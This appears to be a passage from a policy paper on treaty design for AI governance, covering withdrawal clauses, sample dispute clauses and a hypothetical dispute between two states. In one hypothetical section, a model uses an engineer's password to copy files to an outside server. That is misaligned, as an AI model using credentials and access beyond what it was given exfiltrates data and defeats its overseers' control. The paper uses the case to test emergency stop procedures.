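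Governments that recognise each other's AI approvals should therefore put the notice period in a treaty. A court might still strike down the recognition, but the treaty would give it a reason to allow time for adjustment. If Meta's case had involved an unapproved AI model instead of a data transfer, a hospital using the model might have had only days to replace it. Developers should also keep enough test evidence to apply for approval separately in each important market.

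### Approvals, models and chips after exit

Some agreements let people and companies keep acquired rights, as Article 102(6) of the EEA Agreement does after a partial suspension. The EU–Swiss agreement on free movement has a similar clause for individuals, and requires the two sides to settle what happens to rights still being acquired. An AI agreement needs to cover both kinds of rights, because a developer may have one model on sale and another still in testing.

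An AI agreement should adapt, rather than copy, the clauses that protect a worker's right to live abroad after a treaty ends. Unlike that right, an approved model might become more dangerous once the agreement ends, for instance if its home regulator stops checking for new problems. A developer's right to keep offering the model should therefore cover only the version that the regulator approved, last for perhaps six months, and give way to any safety order. Developers with pending applications could transfer their test results to another member's regulator.

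The consequences depend on which state leaves. If a host state leaves, a foreign developer mainly needs to know which local rules will apply next. If the developer's home state leaves, the remaining members lose the regulator they relied on and should re-test the developer's models before the six months run out. A developer that wants to keep its foreign customers could sign a contract with the agreement's technical body and accept inspections directly, though its home state might forbid this.

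Once people have downloaded a model, its developer should keep warning them about newly discovered dangers and publishing safety fixes, wherever the company is based. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer should give customers notice before switching it off, unless a regulator has ordered an immediate stop.

A foreign developer may also have weights and chips inside the departing state. If a French company runs its model in a country that gives notice of withdrawal, that government could seize the hardware or forbid the company to move it. The company should be able to delete or transfer the weights within 30 days of the notice. Keeping the encryption keys in France from the start would be safer still. The agreement should forbid the departing state from obstructing the transfer, but the company should not depend on that promise.

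Some duties have to survive exit. Officials who have seen a foreign developer's test results or training methods must keep them secret after their country leaves, a duty missing from Article XV. Regulators and developers should preserve the records of earlier incidents, and claims about past violations should continue. Long survival periods are possible. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years after exit.

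An AI agreement should keep confidentiality duties in force long after a country leaves, but commercial rights should expire much sooner because they can expose the country to claims after its exit. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but a 20-year survival clause allowed the British oil company Rockhopper to bring a claim the following year over Italy's ban on offshore drilling near its coast. A tribunal awarded Rockhopper about €190 million in 2022, and a review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator.

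Helfer points out in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that withdrawal can end a duty internationally but leave it in force at home, or the reverse. If a president took the United States out of an AI agreement, a statute implementing the training limit would still bind American developers until Congress changed it, unless Congress had written it to expire with the agreement. Leaving out such an expiry clause would be an easy way to slow a sudden exit.

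### Companies that want their country to leave

If its home state left the agreement, a developer could gain a large advantage by training larger models while its competitors stayed under the limit. Finke warns that a fixed expiry date would give companies a common target for lobbying, and that developers who expected the limits to end would buy chips and prepare training runs in advance. If the treaty had no end date, companies could still lobby at any time.

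Governments can't properly ban a company from arguing for withdrawal, and sometimes the company may be right, but they can reduce what it would gain if its country left. The remaining members could refuse to admit any model trained above the agreement's limit after the country leaves, and stop selling chips to the data centres that trained it. A developer that earned $20 billion a year, 40% of it in those member countries, would put $8 billion a year at risk. These measures would restrain a company with many foreign customers much more than one that sold mainly to its own government.

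A developer based elsewhere could move to the departing state, much as The Metals Company used an American subsidiary, so relocation needs a separate rule. From the day a state gives notice, the other members should require a licence before a developer moves model weights or advanced chips there. They should also keep applying the limits to any corporate group whose parent company remains in their territory. They could not stop researchers from taking jobs abroad, and a determined group could take much of the developer's knowledge with them.

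### How difficult should leaving be?

An exit clause makes a treaty safer to join. Helfer argues that governments will accept more obligations, and sometimes deeper ones, if they know they can leave a treaty that turns out badly. But members will invest less in a treaty that others may abandon as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If leaving is too difficult, governments may refuse to join, or stay and break the rules when they become harder to follow.

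A long notice period might help with both problems. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a right to leave insures each state against changed conditions, while a long wait protects it from sudden departures by others. But environmental treaties usually give states time to adapt, and a government that feared a rival's AI system might not believe it had a year to do so.

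A country may cheat on a treaty even when it can easily leave. Russia could have left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with six months' notice. According to the American government, it instead stayed in the treaty, which kept the United States bound by it, and secretly developed a banned missile. A government and its developer might likewise stay in an AI agreement and hide a training run, so no exit clause can replace inspections.

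Having the United States and China as members is more important than making it almost impossible for them to leave. Neither is likely to agree in advance to give up its chips, and each would stay mainly because it expected that, if it left and resumed training, the other would too. Requiring twelve months' notice of withdrawal, with the limits and inspections still in force, would give both time to talk. Independent experts could shorten the period to four months if they confirmed that a non-member was building the capacity to exceed the limit.

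Under these terms, a determined great power could still leave with its chips and resume training a year later. Stricter terms might work for smaller countries that import their chips, because exporters could require the right to reclaim or disable the chips as a condition of sale. Those countries would reasonably complain that leaving was harder for them than for the United States or China. Applying the same clause to every imported chip would partly address the complaint, since it would at least cover the Chinese data centres that use foreign hardware.

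## How would the clauses work together in one dispute?

Withdrawal is a last resort, and the other clauses exist mainly to settle a dispute before a government considers withdrawing. The following hypothetical case shows how they might work.

States A and B have agreed that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations needs an independent evaluation before "deployment", and they accept each other's approvals. A developer incorporated in B trains its models in A and sells them in both countries. Its newest model is above the threshold, and no outside evaluator has tested it. A thousand of the developer's engineers, spread across both countries, already use it to write code through servers in A.

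On day 0, A's highest court rules that using a model inside the company counts as deployment. B's regulator has published guidance saying that it doesn't, and the developer relied on that guidance. The developer now has to stop using the model in A, but it could copy the model to servers in B and keep using it there with the approval of B's regulator. That would comply with the law in both countries and leave the risk almost unchanged.

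### Six sample clauses

The wording below is illustrative and shorter than a real treaty's. Both states would need national laws to make it binding on the developer.

A clause on foreign rulings could read:

> A court or regulator that applies this agreement, or a law listed in Annex 1 that implements it, shall take due account of the other party's final judgments and published regulatory decisions on the same question. If it departs from one, it shall send its reasons to the joint committee within seven days.

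The sample clause adapts Protocol 2 of the Lugano Convention. In the text published by the Norwegian Government, the duty to pay due account applies only to courts, so the sample clause extends it to regulators. The clause also sends every departure to the joint committee, whereas experts meeting under the Lugano Convention can choose whether to refer a problem.

The next clause covers notice and consultation:

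> Each party shall promptly notify the other of any judgment, law or guidance that changes a developer's duties under this agreement. A developer that faces two conflicting readings may give the same notice. The regulators shall acknowledge a notice within 36 hours, explain their readings in writing within five days and send the developer a joint answer within 14 days.

The 36-hour and five-day limits come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which only a government can raise a concern. The duty to report legal changes resembles Article 3 of the US–UK data access agreement, which sets no deadline in the text published by the US Department of Justice. The 14 days replace the six months or more that the joint committee has under Article 102 of the EEA Agreement. The main change is that the developer can give notice itself, so two regulators that would rather avoid an argument cannot leave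 the notice unanswered.

Interim conduct needs its own rule:

> Until it receives a joint or expert answer, the developer shall follow the reading that restricts the disputed activity more. It shall preserve its records and shall not move the activity elsewhere to avoid the restriction. Neither party shall penalise it for complying. If a model causes or threatens serious harm, either regulator may order an immediate stop, and shall give its evidence to the experts within three days.

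This adapts the interim measures of the International Court of Justice, but it applies to the company automatically, without a government's request. Ordinary trade rules offer little to copy. Under Part Six of the EU–UK trade agreement, *Dispute Settlement and Horizontal Provisions*, "temporary remedies" are available only after a tribunal has ruled, and consist of compensation or the suspension of obligations between the two governments.

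If the regulators disagree, somebody else has to interpret the rule:

> If the regulators do not agree within 14 days, either of them or the developer may ask three independent experts, drawn by lot from an agreed list, what the rule means. The experts shall publish an answer within 14 days. That answer binds both regulators' future conduct until a tribunal replaces it. Either party may request a tribunal within seven days of the answer. The tribunal shall form within five days and rule within 30 days after that.

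The expert stage adapts the technical body in Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which already lets researchers ask questions. The sample clause adds a deadline and makes the answer binding on regulators, but it does not let the experts change the rule.

The tribunal stage follows the EU–UK agreement's fast track for rebalancing disputes. Under Article 760 of that agreement, the two sides have two days to agree on arbitrators, an official then has one day to draw names by lot, and those chosen have two days to confirm their availability. Each side then has seven days to submit written arguments. Governments have therefore accepted a timetable this short, at least on paper.

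The developer also needs a way to put its case:

> The developer may submit evidence to both regulators, the experts and the tribunal, and may object to an order that it believes this agreement does not allow. Each regulator shall reply within five days. Neither party shall forbid the developer to show its orders to named officials of the other party. The developer may not claim damages or delay a stop order under this clause.

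This procedure adapts the objection procedure in Article 5 of the US–UK data access agreement, but the developer can approach both governments at once instead of starting with the one that issued the order. The ban on damages follows the same agreement, which gives companies no remedy of their own.

Finally, one party may refuse to follow the answer:

> If a party does not follow an expert answer or a ruling within 30 days, the other party may suspend its recognition of that party's approvals for the models concerned. It may not suspend duties on incident reporting, security or interim conduct. A model approved before the suspension may stay on sale for six months, but only in the approved version and subject to any stop order.

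This adapts the partial suspension in EEA Article 102, but the other party decides whether to suspend, and the developer's acquired rights expire. The list of protected duties follows Article 749 of the EU–UK agreement, which, for example, bars a government that wins a case from suspending social security coordination.

### The dispute day by day

Assume that B's regulator stands by its guidance, and that the experts and then the tribunal agree with A's court.

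| Day | Who acts | What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's highest court | Rules that internal use is deployment | Stop its engineers' use of the model on servers in A |
| 1 | Developer | Notifies both regulators | Keep the model out of use in B as well, and preserve the logs |
| 3 | Both regulators | Have acknowledged the notice | No change |
| 6 | Both regulators | Explain their readings in writing | Send evidence if it wishes |
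| 15 | Developer | Receives no joint answer and asks the experts | No change |
| 29 | Experts | Answer that internal use is deployment | Obtain an evaluation before using the model again in either state |
| 36 | B | Requests a tribunal on the last possible day | Follow the experts' answer |
| 41 | A and B | Complete the appointment of the tribunal | Follow the experts' answer |
| 71 | Tribunal | Confirms the answer | Follow the ruling |

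The developer gets a binding answer after 29 days and a final one after 71. Meanwhile, it can keep selling its older models and training the new one, since neither regulator treats training as deployment.

The stop costs something even so. If each engineer costs $2,000 per working day and works 20% more slowly without the model, the 20 working days between day 1 and day 29 cost

1,000 × $2,000 × 0.2 × 20 = $8 million.

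The delay to the developer's next model could cost far more. But the developer can shorten the stop by ordering an independent evaluation on day 1. An evaluated model satisfies both readings, so if the evaluation took three weeks, the developer's engineers could use the model again on day 22, a week before the experts' answer. The dispute would then matter only for later models.

If the experts agreed with B, A's regulator could no longer demand an evaluation, but the court's judgment would still be part of A's law. The EU–UK agreement deliberately allows this kind of conflict, since under Article 754 a tribunal's ruling does not bind domestic courts on the meaning of domestic law. A could avoid the conflict by defining "deployment" in its implementing law as whatever the experts or the tribunal decide it means. A's judges might object on constitutional grounds, as American judges did with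 decisions under the Montreal Protocol.

The count also starts late, because a case can take years to reach a country's highest court, and the engineers may have used the model throughout. The developer could have given notice as soon as A's regulator first disagreed with B's guidance, but a company that benefits from the more lenient reading has little reason to do so. The regulators should therefore use the clause themselves when a lawsuit begins.

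### The same dispute with trade-treaty deadlines

Now suppose that the treaty had copied the EU–UK procedure. A would ask for consultations on day 1, arguing that B was breaking the agreement by permitting the untested model. Consultations may last 30 days and the choice of arbitrators another 15. The tribunal then has 130 days, so A would get its ruling on day

1 + 30 + 15 + 130 = 176,

provided that the arbitrators accepted their appointments at once. The tribunal could take 30 days more if it explained the delay. As the Institute for Government explains, the tribunal's time is halved in urgent cases. Urgent consultations also end after 20 days, which brings the ruling forward to day 101.

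The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) normally allows 60 days for consultations and up to nine months from the creation of a panel, or 12 months if a party appeals. The last column below again assumes that task length doubles every four months.

| Procedure | Day of the binding answer | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sample clauses, expert answer | 29 | 1.2 times |
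| Sample clauses, tribunal | 71 | 1.5 times |
| EU–UK agreement, urgent case | 101 | 1.8 times |
| EU–UK agreement, ordinary case | 176 | 2.7 times |
| WTO, without an appeal | About 335, plus the wait for a panel | At least 6.7 times |
| WTO, with an appeal | About 426, plus the wait for a panel | At least 11 times |

The sandeel case took 377 days, from the EU's request for consultations on 16 April 2024 (European Commission, *Request for the establishment of an Arbitration Tribunal*) to the ruling on 28 April 2025 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025). That is more than twice as long as the ordinary EU–UK deadlines suggest.

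The tribunal took about seven months to form, although the treaty's deadlines allow for only 45 days. It formed in November 2024, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025). The treaty sets no deadline for the complaining government to request a tribunal once consultations fail. Under the sample clauses, the developer can go to the experts on day 15 even if neither government wants to.

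Under Article 754, a ruling on day 176 would bind the two governments but create no rights or obligations for companies, including the developer. B would have 30 days to explain how it would comply or how much time it needed. If A objected to B's timetable, A would have to wait another 20 days before asking the tribunal to set one, and the tribunal would have 20 days to answer. It could be day 246 before anyone knew when B had to change its guidance. In the meantime, the engineers could use the model in B.

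The slower procedure does have advantages. In the sandeel case, the tribunal held a three-day hearing and sent an interim report to both governments, and each asked it to reconsider particular points. A tribunal with 30 days has no time for that and will make more mistakes. This is tolerable in the invented case because a wrong answer would mean an unnecessary evaluation for the developer. Mistakes would be harder to accept if the question were whether to ban a model permanently, so the tribunal should be able to take longer over such cases while the experts' answer stays in force.

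### If the developer moves its training to a third state

Suppose that on day 8 the developer starts training its next model in State C, which has not joined the agreement. The interim conduct clause still prevents the developer from moving the engineers' use of the current model to C. But the clause does not stop the new training run, because A and B disagree about internal use, not training.

The technical interpretation clause works best here. After day 29, B's regulator must treat internal use as deployment. Since the developer is a company from B, it needs an evaluation before its engineers use the new model, wherever the model was trained. B's law would also have to cover the developer's foreign subsidiaries. A can also refuse to admit an unevaluated model to its market.

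C's courts and regulators have no obligation to A or B, so they need not respect either state's rulings. Checking compliance also becomes difficult. A's regulator could inspect the old servers on its own territory, but for the new ones it has to rely on records that B's regulator obtains from the parent company, and C's law may forbid the company to hand them over. A could respond by allowing the new model onto its market only if the developer lets inspectors into the data centre in C. That would work as long as the developer wanted to sell the model in A, but it would not help with a model that the company kept for itself.

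### If B claims national security

On day 5, B announces that its armed forces use the model and forbids the developer from showing the logs to anyone from A. This breaches the clause on developer submissions, but a company will rarely defy its own government on security, so the clause fails in practice.

The experts can still answer on day 29. They only have to decide whether "deployment" includes use inside a company, which requires few facts about this particular model. They could not answer if the dispute were about what the model had done, because the evidence would be in the logs. This is a good reason to ask the experts what a rule means separately from whether a developer broke it.

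What happens during the dispute depends on what B does. If B only keeps the logs secret, the engineers' use of the model stays suspended. If B orders the developer to run the model for B's armed forces, the developer has to break one country's law, and A cannot protect it from punishment in B. But A controls the servers, and it could reasonably ask why B's armed forces would depend on computers in another country, which makes B's claim look weak.

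Inspectors that both governments trust could check the claim. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires both the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection to approve the team, and it lets the inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. If B refused the inspection and its regulator ignored the experts' answer for 30 days, A could suspend recognition of B's approvals for the developer's models. That would keep unevaluated models out of A's market but would not make a model running in B safer.

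### If the model proves dangerous on day 10

On day 10 the developer finds in its logs that the model used one engineer's password to copy files to an outside server before the engineers stopped using the model. Either regulator can now order an immediate stop to everything the model does, including its training, without first settling what "deployment" means. The interim clause has already helped, because the engineers stopped using the model nine days earlier. Under the EU–UK deadlines, B would not have to reply to A's request for consultations until day 11.

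Each regulator can enforce the stop only where it has power. A's regulator can shut down the servers on A's territory, while B's can order the company to switch off any other copies. The regulator that ordered the stop must show its evidence to the experts by day 13. If the files turn out to be harmless test data, it must lift the order.

The notice clause does not apply here because it covers changes in the law, not accidents. None of the six clauses would require the developer to report what it found, so the agreement also needs a separate reporting duty. The clauses also provide no way to retrieve the copied files. If the outside server is in a third country, A and B have to ask that country for help.

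### If A gives notice of withdrawal

Suppose a new government in A gives 12 months' notice on day 20. The agreement binds A until day 385, so the experts and the tribunal have time to finish. With the 90 days' notice that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, A would remain a party until day 110, which is still after the final ruling on day 71. With 90 days' notice and the EU–UK timetable, the ordinary ruling would come 66 days after A had left.

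The threat of suspension becomes much weaker because A's recognition of B's approvals will end soon anyway, so B's regulator might ignore the experts' answer. The wind-down also fails, because the sample wording protects approved models only after a suspension. Adding the words "or withdrawal" would give the developer six months after A's exit to obtain new approvals in A.

The developer will also want to move the model's weights out of A before the government can seize them, but the interim clause forbids it to move the disputed activity. The sensible solution is to let the developer send an encrypted copy to B and forbid anyone to run it until the experts answer, only nine days after A's notice. If A seized the servers first, the developer would have to rely on any copy it already had in B.

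After day 385, A's court ruling remains part of A's law, so the developer still needs an evaluation before its engineers use a new model there. But B no longer has to follow the experts' answer, so its regulator could bring back the old guidance the next day. The developer could then move its engineers' work to servers in B.
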